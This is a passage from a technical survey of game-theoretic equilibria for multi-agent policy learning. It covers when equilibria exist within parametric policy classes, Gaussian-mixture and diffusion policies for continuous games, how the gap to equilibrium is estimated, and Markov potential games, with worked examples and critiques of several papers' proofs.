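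Accuracy also differs from performance, since the capped class in the table has the larger gap but gives both countries higher returns. *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) studies when a player can gain by restricting only its own class. Its theorem covers two-player games with a unique equilibrium inside the players' ranges, smooth losses that are jointly convex in both players' choices, and a rival whose best reply depends on the first player's choice. If some other profile is better for the first player than this equilibrium and no worse for the rival, the first player can restrict its class so that the new equilibrium is better for itself.

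When each player chooses one number, the reason is that a small change in the player's own choice at the equilibrium has no first-order effect on its loss, but the rival's response to that change does. A restriction commits the player to the change. With several numbers per player, the rival's response might change only components that do not affect the first player, so the theorem needs another assumption to rule this out.

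If country 1 restricted itself to w₁ ≥ 0.55 in the fishing game, country 2's best reply would be 0.2475. Country 1's return from a stock of 1 would rise from −20.48 to −19.04, while country 2's would fall to −27.03. Capping w₁ at 0.3 would instead leave country 1 worse off, because country 2 would respond by catching more.

Handina and Mazumdar also build a Markov game with a chain of 50 states. The learner chooses between two actions, each with probability between 1 − p̄ and p̄, and its rewards grow along the chain. Its opponent advances the game only if the learner plays its favoured action with probability below a threshold. As p̄ falls from 1 towards ½, the learner's policy class shrinks and its equilibrium payoff broadly rises, though not smoothly.

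### Classes that never reach their best policy

Networks often keep an action between 0 and 1 by passing their output through a sigmoid, a = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The action approaches 1 as w grows but never reaches it. If a radio user gets the highest reward at full power, a = 1, then a larger w is always better, so the user has no best parameter and the game has no in-class equilibrium. It still has an in-class ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

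Suppose the reward is a. Gradient ascent from w = 0 with step size 1 reaches w ≈ 6.9 and a ≈ 0.999 after about a thousand steps, and w keeps growing logarithmically with the number of steps. Capping w at 10 restores a best parameter, whose action is only 0.00005 short of full power.

This failure arises when the best action lies at an end of the sigmoid's range. A shared limit that is tight inside the range does not cause it. For example, in the shared-capacity game with limit x + y ≤ 1, two sigmoids with parameters log 3 and −log 3 reach the variational equilibrium (¾, ¼) exactly.

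The underlying problem is that the class is not closed, meaning that a sequence of its policies can converge to a policy outside it. According to *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018), this is true of networks of any fixed size with any activation function used in practice, when one measures distance by an average error over the inputs. For example, let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function

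n · ReLU(x − 0.6 + 1/n) − n · ReLU(x − 0.6)

needs only two hidden units. It climbs from 0 to 1 just before x = 0.6, and the climb gets steeper as n grows. In the limit it becomes a rule that switches on abruptly at 0.6, which no such network can represent, because every ReLU network is continuous. If that rule is a player's best reply, the weights must grow without bound as the player approaches it. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) traces the result for sigmoid networks to Girosi and Poggio in 1990. Both works report that a class with a fixed architecture and bounded weights is closed.

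Some claims that in-class equilibria exist are made without accounting for this. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues assume a convex parameter set, smooth rewards and transitions, and bounded sets of states and actions at which the rewards exceed some level. The radio user meets all these conditions and still has no best parameter, because the conditions bound the actions but not the parameters. Chen and Paternain (2025), in *Learning Closed-Loop Parametric Nash Equilibria of Multi-Agent Collaborative Field Coverage*, base their existence claim on similar assumptions, with the same gap. Their experiments do not depend on that claim, because the drones choose among six moves on a small grid.

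### A closed and convex class with no equilibrium

A game may have no equilibrium within a policy class, even if the class is closed, bounded and convex. Bowling and Veloso prove this with a zero-sum game in which each player must use the same action probabilities in every state. A simpler game provides a counterexample in the same way.

Player 2 walks into a left or a right room, and then both players make a choice there. Player 2 goes left with probability q and must choose "left" inside the room with the same probability q. Player 1 chooses "up" with probability p in either room. Player 2 pays 1 if its own two choices differ. If both are left, it pays 1 when player 1 chooses up, and if both are right, it pays 1 when player 1 chooses down. The expected payment is

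2q(1 − q) + q²p + (1 − q)²(1 − p) = −q² + 2pq + 1 − p.

This curve is concave in q, so player 2's loss is smallest at an end of the range: at q = 1 if p is below ½, at q = 0 if p is above ½, and at either end if p = ½. Player 1 wants p = 1 when q = 1, and p = 0 when q = 0. In both cases player 2 would then switch to the other end, so no pair (q, p) is an equilibrium.

The fixed-point proof fails because the best replies do not form a convex set. Against p = ½, player 2's loss is ½ at q = 0 and at q = 1, but ¾ at their midpoint. Choosing between q = 0 and q = 1 by a coin toss before the game starts would restore an equilibrium, but that mixture lies outside the class. At p = q = ½ both players' gradients are zero, so gradient play would stop there, although q = ½ is player 2's worst reply.

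If the players could choose separately in each room, player 1 would play up in the left room and down in the right one. Player 2 would then lose 1 whatever it did, and the game would have an equilibrium. Requiring the same probabilities in both rooms removes that equilibrium. The return is quadratic in q because the same parameter is used twice, and a policy's parameters are normally used at many steps.

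### Conditions under which an in-class equilibrium exists

For finitely many states and actions and closed, bounded, nonempty classes, Bowling and Veloso prove that an in-class equilibrium exists in any of these cases:

- The game has a single state, and every class is convex.
- Every class is convex state by state, which means that a player can adjust its action probabilities in one state without changing them in another. This result requires discounted returns.
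- The players' actions do not affect the next state, and every class is convex.
- Only one player's actions affect the next state. That player's class is convex state by state, the other classes are convex, and returns are discounted.
- All players have the same reward. As in single-step games with a common payoff, convexity is not needed.

As an example of actions that do not affect the state, the paper describes instruments on a space probe that follows a fixed path. The instruments can interfere with one another's measurements but cannot change the path.

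Another experiment tested the single-state case in rock-paper-scissors. One player had to play paper exactly half the time, and both players used a learning rule that adjusts its step size according to whether the player is winning. The players' strategies converged to the in-class equilibrium, in which the restricted player plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities ⅓, ½ and ⅙ and loses ⅙ per round on average. Without the restriction, that player could always play rock and win ⅓ per round on average, so the gap over all policies is ½.

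Convexity in each state separately is of little use for most learning methods, because a finite list of parameters cannot set the action separately in each of a continuum of states. Even a policy that divides the state space into cells must use the same action throughout a cell if it is constant there.

Existence can also be proved without convex best replies. If the set of parameter profiles is closed, bounded and convex and the gradients are continuous, then one projected gradient step by every player defines a continuous map from the set to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some profile is left unchanged by this step. That profile is an equilibrium if the returns satisfy gradient domination, meaning that a player's largest possible gain is at most a constant times the largest first-order gain within its parameter set. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis,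 2026) proves existence this way for games with finitely many states and actions. The result covers objectives that are not sums of rewards, such as visiting states in prescribed proportions. The parameters are the action probabilities in each state, so the class contains every stationary policy.

In *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*, Chen and Li (2022) extend this argument to continuous states and actions. They assume closed, bounded and convex parameter sets, bounded rewards, action densities that are concave in the parameters and have well-behaved logarithms, and a positive discounted chance of visiting every state. Their existence theorem is false as stated, and the game with two rooms is a counterexample. In this version, p and q stay between 0.1 and 0.9, and the game repeats forever, starting in the hall or in either room with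 positive probability. Three intervals of states represent the hall and the rooms, and "left" means any action in the lower half of an interval. All the assumptions hold, but the players' best responses still cycle between the ends of their ranges, so there is no equilibrium.

The proof weights the gain in each state by how much more often the deviating player visits it, and replaces every weight by the largest one. This is valid only if the gain is not negative in any state. A player can ensure this if it can adjust its policy in each state separately, but not if its action probabilities in different states are tied together. The concavity assumption also limits the class to densities that are linear in the parameters, because a density must integrate to 1 for every parameter value. This rules out the Gaussian policies that Chen and Li offer as an example.

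Even without such control over each state, Rosen's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, including under shared limits, if each return is concave in the player's own parameters and the theorem's other conditions hold. The fishing game meets these conditions if each w is at least 0.01 and the two add up to at most 0.99. The parameter acts in every season there too, but the logarithm turns the resulting products into concave sums.

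Pattathil and colleagues prove that equilibria exist for a class of log-linear policies, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The return is generally not concave in the weights, even when each action has its own weight. They therefore work with the set of probabilities that the class can produce, which need not be convex. For example, if a single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on three actions, the probabilities are proportional to 1, t and t² for some positive t, and they form a curved line. To make the set convex, they assume that the first d actions have linearly independent vectors of d features and that the features of all the other actions are zero. The class can then produce any positive probabilities that are equal across those other actions.

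They prove that an in-class equilibrium exists for zero-sum games with a single state and a bonus for randomness (entropy). The bonus keeps every probability above zero, so the solution has finite weights. Without the bonus, the best probabilities may include zeros, which no finite weights can produce. For the original game, which has no bonus, their method reaches an in-class ε-equilibrium by adding a bonus that shrinks with ε.

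Existence results for neural networks are mixed. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network generates artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) notes that an equilibrium exists if the generating network can reproduce the real distribution exactly, and proves that if it cannot, there may be no equilibrium for some standard objectives. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) proves that an approximate equilibrium exists in certain zero-sum games between networks, even though the payoffs are not concave in one player's weights and convex in the other's.

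Another condition suits the common practice of training one network for all the agents. In *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues assume that a bounded function T measures each policy's skill. If a new policy earns over ε more than the current policy when all opponents use the current one, its T must be higher by more than some fixed δ_ε > 0. Agents that keep switching to such policies therefore reach an ε-equilibrium after at most (range of T)/δ_ε switches. Vadori and colleagues state the result for the set of all shared policies, but the same argument works within the set of policies that a single network can represent, even if that set is neither closed nor convex.

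## Randomised policies and games with no deterministic equilibrium

In some games with continuous actions, a player whose action is predictable does badly. *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives the examples of a penalty kick and a tennis serve, where each side commits before seeing what the other does. Such games may have equilibria only in randomised policies. A policy-gradient learner can then reach an equilibrium only if its parametric class includes the action distributions that the equilibrium requires. The usual class, Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, often does not include them.

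### A guessing game

Suppose two players choose x and y between −1 and 1. Player 1 maximises (x − y)² and player 2 minimises it. Shah and Parrilo (2008), in *Polynomial stochastic games via sum of squares optimization*, call this a guessing game because player 2 tries to guess player 1's action. The game has no deterministic equilibrium, like the earlier version on the interval from 0 to 1, because player 2 matches any fixed action and player 1 then moves away.

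Now let player 1 play −1 or 1 with equal chance. Against any y, the average payoff is

½(1 + y)² + ½(1 − y)² = 1 + y²,

so player 2's best reply is y = 0. Against y = 0, player 1 earns x², which is at most 1 and reaches 1 at both ends. Neither player can gain, so this is an equilibrium, and its value is 1.

This equilibrium is also the only one. When the players randomise independently, the average payoff is the squared difference between their mean actions plus the two variances. If player 2's action has mean m and variance v, player 1 can get (1 + |m|)² + v, which exceeds 1 unless m and v are both zero. Player 2 must therefore play 0. Player 1 must then play only the two ends of the interval, and with equal probability, since player 2 would otherwise move towards the more likely end.

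Randomising helps because it makes each player's set of best replies convex, as in Fink's proof for finitely many actions. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2007) cites Glicksberg's theorem that every single-step game with continuous payoffs and compact action sets has a randomised equilibrium.

That equilibrium may be simple or very complicated. If the payoffs are polynomials, the other players' expected payoffs depend only on a few averages of a player's action, such as its mean and mean square. A mixture of finitely many actions can reproduce any such averages, so Stein and colleagues conclude that some equilibrium uses finitely many actions. For payoffs of degree 2 in each action, their general bound is four actions per player. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Convex game* gives a sharper bound of two actions for player 1 and one for player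 2, which applies to the guessing game. Stein and colleagues also describe a game by Gross whose payoffs are ratios of polynomials. In its only equilibrium, both players use the Cantor distribution, which spreads over infinitely many points without giving any single point a positive probability, so no finite mixture matches it exactly.

### The guessing game with a changing state

Shah and Parrilo also solve a Markov game built from two guessing games, with a discount factor of 0.5. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between 0 and 1. Player 1 earns (x − y)² in state 1 and −(x − y)² in state 2, so the players swap roles. Only player 1's action affects the next state. The game stays in state 1 with probability x, and moves from state 2 to state 1 with probability 1 − x².

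| State | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 1's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 with probability 0.614, otherwise 0 | 0.614 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 with probability 0.614, otherwise 0 | −0.158 |

In a single-step game on this range, the player trying to avoid a match would choose each end half the time. Here player 1 prefers state 1, so it plays 1 more often to stay there, and player 2 moves its guess from 0.5 to 0.614. At that guess, player 1 is indifferent between 0 and 1 because both earn a total of 0.298. Playing 0 earns 0.377 now and −0.079 later, while playing 1 earns 0.149 now and 0.149 later.

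They compute this solution by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Parrilo had already applied this method to single-step zero-sum games in *Polynomial games and sum of squares optimization*. The extension to Markov games requires finitely many states, polynomial rewards and transitions, and only one player controlling the state. Learning methods are for games without this structure.

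### Why one Gaussian is not enough

A Gaussian policy draws player k's action from a bell curve with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. In the guessing game, let the means lie between −1 and 1 and the standard deviations between two positive limits, and apply the payoff formula even to draws outside the range. The average payoff is then

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂².

Player 1 picks the largest spread and player 2 the smallest, so choosing the means is the same as playing the original deterministic game. The policy class contains no equilibrium or anything close to one. Player 2 can gain at least (μ₁ − μ₂)² by matching player 1's mean, and player 1 can gain at least (1 + |μ₂|)² − (μ₁ − μ₂)² by moving its mean to the endpoint farther from μ₂. These gains add up to at least 1, so one of the players can always gain at least ½.

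Gradient play may still stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. With fixed spreads, both players' slopes equal 2(μ₁ − μ₂), so from (0.1, 0) both means rise at the same speed until player 1's mean reaches 1, and then player 2's catches up. At (1, 1) both slopes are zero, although player 1 could gain 4 by moving its mean to −1.

If the game instead clips every draw to the range, there is still no equilibrium within the policy class. When player 2 is centred on 0, player 1 does better with its mean off centre, and player 2 then does better by shifting its mean the same way. But a very wide clipped Gaussian comes close to the equilibrium. With mean 0 and standard deviation 10, about 92% of draws land on −1 or 1, and the best-response gap is only 0.053 if player 2 plays 0. Kubíček and colleagues' claim that a single Gaussian can never approximate an even mix of −1 and 1 is true without clipping,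 but not when −1 and 1 are the ends of a clipped range. A wide clipped Gaussian fails as an approximation when the equilibrium mixes actions between the ends of the range.

The equilibrium can be represented exactly by two-point mixtures, in which each player chooses two actions and the probability of each. Player 1 plays −1 and 1 with probability ½ each, and player 2 sets both of its actions to 0. This is an equilibrium over all policies, so it is also an equilibrium within the class of two-point mixtures. Gradient learning can still miss it, because the gradient pushes each of player 1's actions away from player 2's average action. If both of player 1's actions start above that average, both move towards 1 and the mixture collapses to a single action.

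### Learned mixtures of Gaussians

The method of Kubíček and colleagues, Magnetic Mixture Policy Optimization (MMPO), replaces the single Gaussian with several. For each decision, a neural network outputs K means, K standard deviations and K probabilities. The policy picks one of the K Gaussians at random and draws the action from it. Training is for two-player zero-sum games and runs as follows:

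1. The current policy plays against itself. At each decision, the program records which Gaussian it picked and which action it drew.
2. A second network, the critic, estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the policy's average in that situation.
3. One loss raises the probability of Gaussians that led to good actions. Another shifts the mean and spread of the chosen Gaussian towards good actions. Both use the clipping rule of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, which limits how far one update can move the policy.
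4. Both losses include a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the "magnet", and a bonus for randomness.
5. After a fixed number of updates, 500 in single-step games and 1,000 in most sequential ones, the current policy becomes the new magnet.

The penalty is η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

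### What the penalty does to the solution

With the penalty, learning converges, but to the solution of a different game. Suppose player 1 chooses x to maximise xy and player 2 chooses y to minimise it, with x and y both between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is (0, 0), but plain gradient play spirals away from it. Now let x and y be the means of two Gaussians with fixed spreads, and let the penalty be the squared distance from the magnet's mean. If the magnet is at (1, 0), player 1 maximises xy − (x − 1)² and player 2 minimises xy + y². Each player's gradient is zero at (0.8, −0.4), and small enough gradient steps converge to that point. This point is not an equilibrium of the original game, because player 1 could gain 0.72 by switching to x = −1.

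Moving the magnet to (0.8, −0.4) gives the next solution, (0.48, −0.64). Each replacement brings the solution about 11% closer to (0, 0), so after 21 replacements it is within 0.1. But the best-response gap falls from 1 at the first magnet to 0.72 at the first solution, then goes back up to 0.95 at the second. Kubíček and colleagues likewise note that their proof guarantees a shrinking distance to equilibrium, but not a smaller gap at every step. A stronger penalty makes each solution easier to reach but keeps it closer to the magnet, so more replacements are needed.

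Their convergence theorem assumes a convex–concave game, in which each player's payoff is concave in its own action. It also assumes that every Gaussian has the same small spread σ_min, that the penalty is strong enough, and that the players solve each penalised game exactly. The solutions then converge to a profile at which the two players' possible gains add up to at most (M₁ + M₂)σ_min²/2, where Mₖ is the largest curvature of the payoff in player k's action. This error remains because the Gaussians always add some noise.

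The guessing game is not convex–concave, and the penalty can make the method converge to the wrong point. If each player uses one Gaussian with a fixed spread, the magnet has both means at 0 and the penalty is strong, the unique penalised solution is (0, 0). Replacing the magnet with this solution leaves it unchanged, although player 1 could gain 1 by moving its mean to either end. The theorem also does not cover the full method, which trains several Gaussians at once.

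### Results for mixtures

Kubíček and colleagues first tested the penalty on its own in the game with payoff xy and in two similar higher-dimensional games. With exact gradients, gradient descent converged to the equilibrium with the penalty but not without it. With neural networks and sampled play, the penalty reduced the gap by at least a factor of ten, though the gap stayed fairly large in one game.

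They then compared MMPO with four baselines, using five random seeds:

- PPO with a single Gaussian.
- Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains replies to the opponent's average past play.
- Policy space response oracles (PSRO), which keep a growing collection of policies, repeatedly add a best reply to the current mixture and solve for a new mixture. The comparison included single-step and sequential games.
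- Randomised policy networks, which turn random input directly into actions. The comparison included only single-step games.

In a single-step game, both players choose from −2 to 2, and in equilibrium each plays −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Two Gaussians should be enough, but MMPO needed three to converge reliably, because with two, sometimes neither could reach −1 from where it started. An evenly spaced grid of actions that misses −1 and 1 cannot get arbitrarily close to this equilibrium. In another game, where the equilibrium spreads over the whole range, PSRO got closer to equilibrium than MMPO because it kept adding Gaussians.

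The sequential games were Kuhn and Leduc, two small poker games with continuous bets, and two versions of Blotto, in which players divide resources over 3 or 5 turns. A single Gaussian policy failed in all but Leduc. Kubíček and colleagues report that MMPO matched or beat PSRO's final policies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. They also report that PSRO got closer to equilibrium with longer training, so MMPO's advantage is mainly speed.

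They also trained a policy for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em for four days on one GPU, using five Gaussians for the bet size. Over 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 annual computer poker competition, the policy won 13.5 ± 36.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is roughly a draw. This shows that the method scales to a large game, but not that the policy is near equilibrium, because it was tested against only one opponent.

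### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy can produce actions in many separate clusters and, unlike a mixture, doesn't require choosing the number of Gaussians in advance. It starts from random noise and uses a neural network to remove the noise in steps (20 in *DiffNash*) until an action remains.

The method trains these policies by online mirror descent (OMD), which multiplies the probability of each action a by exp(u(a)/η), where u(a) is the action's average payoff against the opponent's current policy, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two actions start at 50% each and have payoffs of 1 and 0, then with η = 1 their new probabilities are 73% and 27%. The update is equivalent to maximising the average payoff minus a KL penalty for leaving the previous policy. At an equilibrium, all the actions in use have the same average payoff, so the update changes nothing. The penalty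 therefore slows learning without moving the equilibrium, unlike a penalty for leaving a fixed magnet policy.

A diffusion model has no list of probabilities to multiply, so the method works through samples. Each player's update runs as follows:

1. Draw 128 of the opponent's past actions from a stored buffer.
2. Weight each one by how much likelier the opponent's current policy is to choose it than the policy that produced it. The exact ratio is expensive to compute, so the method estimates it from how well the two networks remove noise from that action, and caps it at 10.
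3. Draw 256 of the player's own actions and estimate each one's average payoff u against the weighted opponent actions.
4. Add noise to the player's own actions and train the network to remove it, multiplying each action's error by exp(u/η). Better actions count for more, so the network learns to produce the updated distribution.
5. Repeat the last two steps 20 times, then add 32 new actions to the buffer.

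After 2,000 rounds, the method returns the average of all the policies it produced. In zero-sum games, the averages can converge even if the individual policies keep cycling. Once a player's current actions have become much less varied, the method also replays some of that player's old actions, which make up about 1% of each batch.

The tests used two-player, single-step games. In the forest game, guards and loggers choose positions in a circular forest, and loggers gain trees but are penalised if a guard catches them. In the Blotto games, players divide a budget among 6 or 10 battlefields. The symmetric version rewards allocating more than the opponent to each battlefield, while the band version has a known equilibrium on a narrow band of allocations.

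Two of the three baselines use fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's average past play. DeepFP uses it to train a network that turns noise into actions, and DiffFP uses it to train diffusion policies. The third baseline, Neural OMD, uses mirror descent to train a single Gaussian squashed into the allowed range. The table gives gaps averaged over five seeds. Each gap is the sum of both players' gains, so it is between one and two times the best-response gap defined earlier.

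| Game | DeepFP | Neural OMD | DiffFP | DiffNash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1, 1 guard and 1 logger | 245.8 | 216.6 | 493.0 | 79.5 |
| Forest 1, 3 of each | 373.3 | 314.5 | 741.3 | 122.1 |
| Forest 2, 1 of each | 330.3 | 313.7 | 357.8 | 264.4 |
| Forest 2, 3 of each | 687.4 | 500.1 | 821.6 | 300.7 |
| Forest 3, 5 of each | 565.7 | 761.1 | 800.9 | 528.2 |
| Forest 4, 5 of each | 776.6 | 1140.9 | 822.7 | 622.6 |
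| Symmetric Blotto, 6 battlefields | 6.854 | 6.807 | 0.919 | 0.942 |
| Symmetric Blotto, 10 battlefields | 9.525 | 7.233 | 1.506 | 1.724 |
| Band Blotto, 6 battlefields | 0.688 | 0.836 | 1.038 | 0.501 |
| Band Blotto, 10 battlefields | 0.696 | 0.793 | 1.446 | 0.531 |

*DiffNash* summarises these results as reductions of 35.6% in the forest games and 24.7% in Blotto relative to the strongest baseline. These figures compare averages over all settings, against DeepFP in the forest games and DiffFP in Blotto. In symmetric Blotto, DiffFP did slightly better than DiffNash, and in forest 3 the confidence intervals of DiffNash and DeepFP overlap widely.

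The remaining gaps are also large. In forest 1, with one guard and one logger, the best logger position found gave the logger a payoff of 97 against the learned guard, while the best guard position found limited the learned logger's payoff to about 17. At an equilibrium, these two payoffs would be equal.

In forest 2 with three guards and three loggers, the richer diffusion policy improved on the single squashed Gaussian only when the method also replayed the player's own old actions. The gap was 301 with replay and 797 without it, compared with 500 for the Gaussian.

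### Estimating the gap with a trained opponent

Kubíček and colleagues compute the gap exactly in Kuhn poker, but in Leduc and Blotto they freeze the learned policy and train a new opponent against it with PPO. Training the opponent took up to 12 hours, whereas training the policy took less than 4. The opponent can use a single narrow Gaussian even if the frozen policy is a mixture, because there is always a deterministic best reply to fixed policies.

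The result is only a lower bound on the true gain, because training may not find the best reply. In the guessing game, suppose player 1 mixes −1 and 1 equally and player 2 plays 0.5, so player 1's average payoff is 1.25. Player 1's best deviation is −1, which earns 2.25, a gain of 1. A gradient-trained deviator that starts at 0.8 climbs to 1 and earns 0.25, so the estimated gain is −1.

A player can always keep its current policy, so the true gain cannot be negative. Some of the Blotto estimates were negative, which Kubíček and colleagues attribute to their being lower bounds. In Texas hold'em they used a poker-specific search called local best response, which scored −1,623 ± 159 against the final policy. Because the search lost heavily, its score is not useful for judging how much a perfect opponent could win. Including the current policy among the candidates would raise negative estimates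 to zero, but they would still be only lower bounds.

Such estimates can also mislead comparisons because they are only lower bounds. A method with an estimated gap of 0.2 could have a larger true gap than one with an estimated gap of 0.5 if the first method's policy is harder to train against.

Sampling noise can instead make the estimated gain too high. Suppose a search tests 50 deviations that all have a true gain of 0, and each measurement has an error with standard deviation 1. The highest measured gain will be about 2.2 on average. Re-evaluating the chosen deviation on fresh samples removes this bias. In the forest games, *DiffNash* repeatedly keeps the best 10 of 50 candidates and perturbs them, using 100 sampled opponent actions to evaluate each candidate. It then re-evaluates the best candidate on 1,000 sampled actions.

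Bounding the gap from above requires knowing how much payoffs can change between the tested actions. For symmetric Blotto, *DiffNash* finds the best reply on a grid of allocations with spacing 1/1024. The payoff on each battlefield changes by at most 16 times the change in a player's allocation there. With six battlefields, rounding any allocation to the grid therefore lowers the payoff by less than 6 × 16/1024 ≈ 0.094. Apart from sampling error, the true gap for both players together is at most 0.19 above the estimate. The forest games allow no such bound, because moving a guard slightly can decide whether it catches a logger.

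## Potential games, where one control problem yields an equilibrium

In most games, finding an equilibrium means solving a control problem for each player at once, and each problem changes whenever another player's policy does. In Markov potential games, however, a single function changes by the same amount as a player's return whenever that player alone changes its policy, so maximising this function as if one decision-maker controlled all the players yields an equilibrium.

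### One function that tracks every player's gain

Let Jₖ(w) again be player k's return when the players use the parameters w = (w₁, …, w_N). The game is a Markov potential game if some function Φ satisfies

Jₖ(wₖ′, w₋ₖ) − Jₖ(wₖ, w₋ₖ) = Φ(wₖ′, w₋ₖ) − Φ(wₖ, w₋ₖ)

for every player k and all parameters. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues also require Φ to be a discounted sum, Φ(w) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(xₜ, aₜ) ], so that maximising it is an ordinary control problem with reward φ. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, use a broader definition for games with finitely many states and actions, in which Φ may be any function of the starting state and the policies.

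Suppose w* maximises Φ over all allowed profiles. If player k could gain by changing its own parameters in an allowed way, Φ would rise by the same amount, which is impossible. So w* is an in-class equilibrium. Similarly, if an allowed profile brings Φ to within ε of its maximum, no player can gain more than ε.

As with a common payoff, this argument requires shared limits but not convexity. In the earlier unit-square game with separate limits, player 1 maximises x and player 2 minimises y, so x − y is a potential. Among the profiles that satisfy both limits, x − y is largest at (0, 0). This is not an equilibrium, because player 1 can gain by moving to (½, 0), which breaks only player 2's limit.

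Some equilibria do not maximise Φ. Suppose two players choose actions between 0 and 1 and each earns a₁a₂. Then Φ = a₁a₂ has its maximum at (1, 1), but (0, 0) is also an equilibrium, because neither player can raise the product alone. Each player's payoff gradient is zero there, so gradient play that starts at (0, 0) never leaves it.

When returns are smooth and each parameter has its own interval, we can test for a potential Φ by checking whether ∂²Jₖ/∂wₖ∂wⱼ equals ∂²Jⱼ/∂wₖ∂wⱼ for every pair of players k and j. If Φ exists, both must equal its mixed derivative ∂²Φ/∂wₖ∂wⱼ.

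Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic equilibrium. Their proof starts from a profile that maximises Φ and replaces one player's policy with a deterministic best reply. This cannot lower the player's return, and it cannot raise it because Φ is at its maximum, so the new profile also maximises Φ. Repeating this for each player produces a deterministic profile. Games whose equilibria are all randomised, such as rock-paper-scissors, therefore have no potential function.

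### From a policy class to an equilibrium

The method of Valcarcel Macua and colleagues has four steps:

1. Choose a parametric class for each player.
2. Find the per-step potential φ.
3. Find the parameters w that maximise the expected discounted sum of φ, subject to the transition rule and all the limits. Any suitable method for single-agent control or reinforcement learning can do this.
4. Give each player k its own part wₖ of the solution.

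The result is an in-class equilibrium for the starting state used in step 3, but not necessarily for others.

The easiest way to find φ is to split each reward into a common term and a term that the player cannot affect:

rₖ = φ + Θₖ

In the radio example, let hₖaₖ be the strength at which the receiver hears user k. With two users, user 1's data rate splits as follows:

log(1 + h₁a₁/(1 + h₂a₂)) = log(1 + h₁a₁ + h₂a₂) − log(1 + h₂a₂)

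The common term is the logarithm that contains both users' signals, and the remaining term depends only on user 2. Suppose h₁ = h₂ = 1 and user 2 transmits at power 1. If user 1 raises its power from 0 to 1, its rate rises from 0 to log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The common term rises by the same amount, from log 2 to log 3.

Their second theorem states that a game is a Markov potential game if and only if such a split exists and meets two conditions. Θₖ must not depend on player k's own parameters, and its average slope must be zero in every part of the state that enters player k's policy or reward. The paper lists three cases that meet these conditions:

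- All players have the same reward, so Θₖ = 0.
- Θₖ depends only on the other players' parameters, not on the state.
- Each player's policy and reward involve a separate part of the state.

Their first theorem uses derivatives instead. Write rₖ(x, w) for player k's reward in state x when everyone uses the parameters w. For every pair of players k and j, these equalities must hold on average over the randomness:

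- ∂²rₖ/∂wⱼ∂x = ∂²rⱼ/∂wₖ∂x
- ∂²rₖ/∂x∂x = ∂²rⱼ/∂x∂x
- ∂²rₖ/∂wⱼ∂wₖ = ∂²rⱼ/∂wₖ∂wⱼ

The theorem then gives φ as the integral of the rewards' gradients along a path through the states and parameters. Both theorems also assume that the state and parameter sets are convex, the rewards are twice continuously differentiable, and the transitions and constraints are continuously differentiable. The constraints must satisfy a regularity condition such as the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification.

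With linear policies, a country in the fishing game earns log(wₖx) = log wₖ + log x. For two countries, the per-step potential is

φ = log x + log w₁ + log w₂,

and country 1's remaining term is −log w₂, which it cannot affect. Maximising the discounted sum of φ gives w₁ = w₂ ≈ 0.355, the equilibrium found earlier. The path formula printed in the paper would instead give 2 log x + log w₁ + log w₂, because it adds the slope in x once for each country. That is the sum of the two rewards, and its maximum at 0.275 each is not an equilibrium. The paper's own solution of the game counts log x only once and is correct.

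Whether a game has a potential also depends on the policy class. Suppose each country chooses both the factor and the exponent in its rule wₖx^pₖ. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 log w₁ + p₁S and 10 log w₂ + p₂S, where S is the discounted sum of the logarithms of the stock. The mixed derivatives in w₁ and w₂ are p₁ and p₂ times the same number. That number is nonzero near p₁ = p₂ = 1, so the derivatives differ there whenever p₁ ≠ p₂. The fishing game therefore has a potential for linear rules but not for this larger class.

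Valcarcel Macua and colleagues argue that the control problem has a solution because the discounted sum of φ and the set of states and actions with high enough rewards are both bounded. A best parameter may still not exist, as in the example of the radio user with a sigmoid policy. But if the allowed parameter profiles form a nonempty, closed and bounded set and Φ is continuous on it, then Φ has a maximum, so an in-class equilibrium exists.

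### The potential is not total welfare

The fishing game shows that a profile can maximise the potential without maximising the sum of the players' returns. The table gives both quantities for two countries that start from a stock of 1.

| Each country's w | Potential Φ | Sum of returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.275 (joint optimum) | −32.35 | −38.89 |
| 0.355 (equilibrium) | −30.84 | −40.96 |

The two columns rank the profiles in opposite orders. A larger stock benefits both countries, so the sum of returns includes log x twice. The potential includes it only once, because a country deciding whether to fish less counts only its own benefit.

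### Why the solution has equal prices

The proof of the 2018 theorem also links the method to variational equilibrium. It matches the first-order (KKT) conditions of the players' separate problems to those of the single control problem by giving every player the control problem's multipliers.

Suppose the players share a limit G(w) ≤ 0, and let μ be its multiplier in the control problem. For player k's parameters, the control problem requires

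∇ₖΦ(w) = μ∇ₖG(w).

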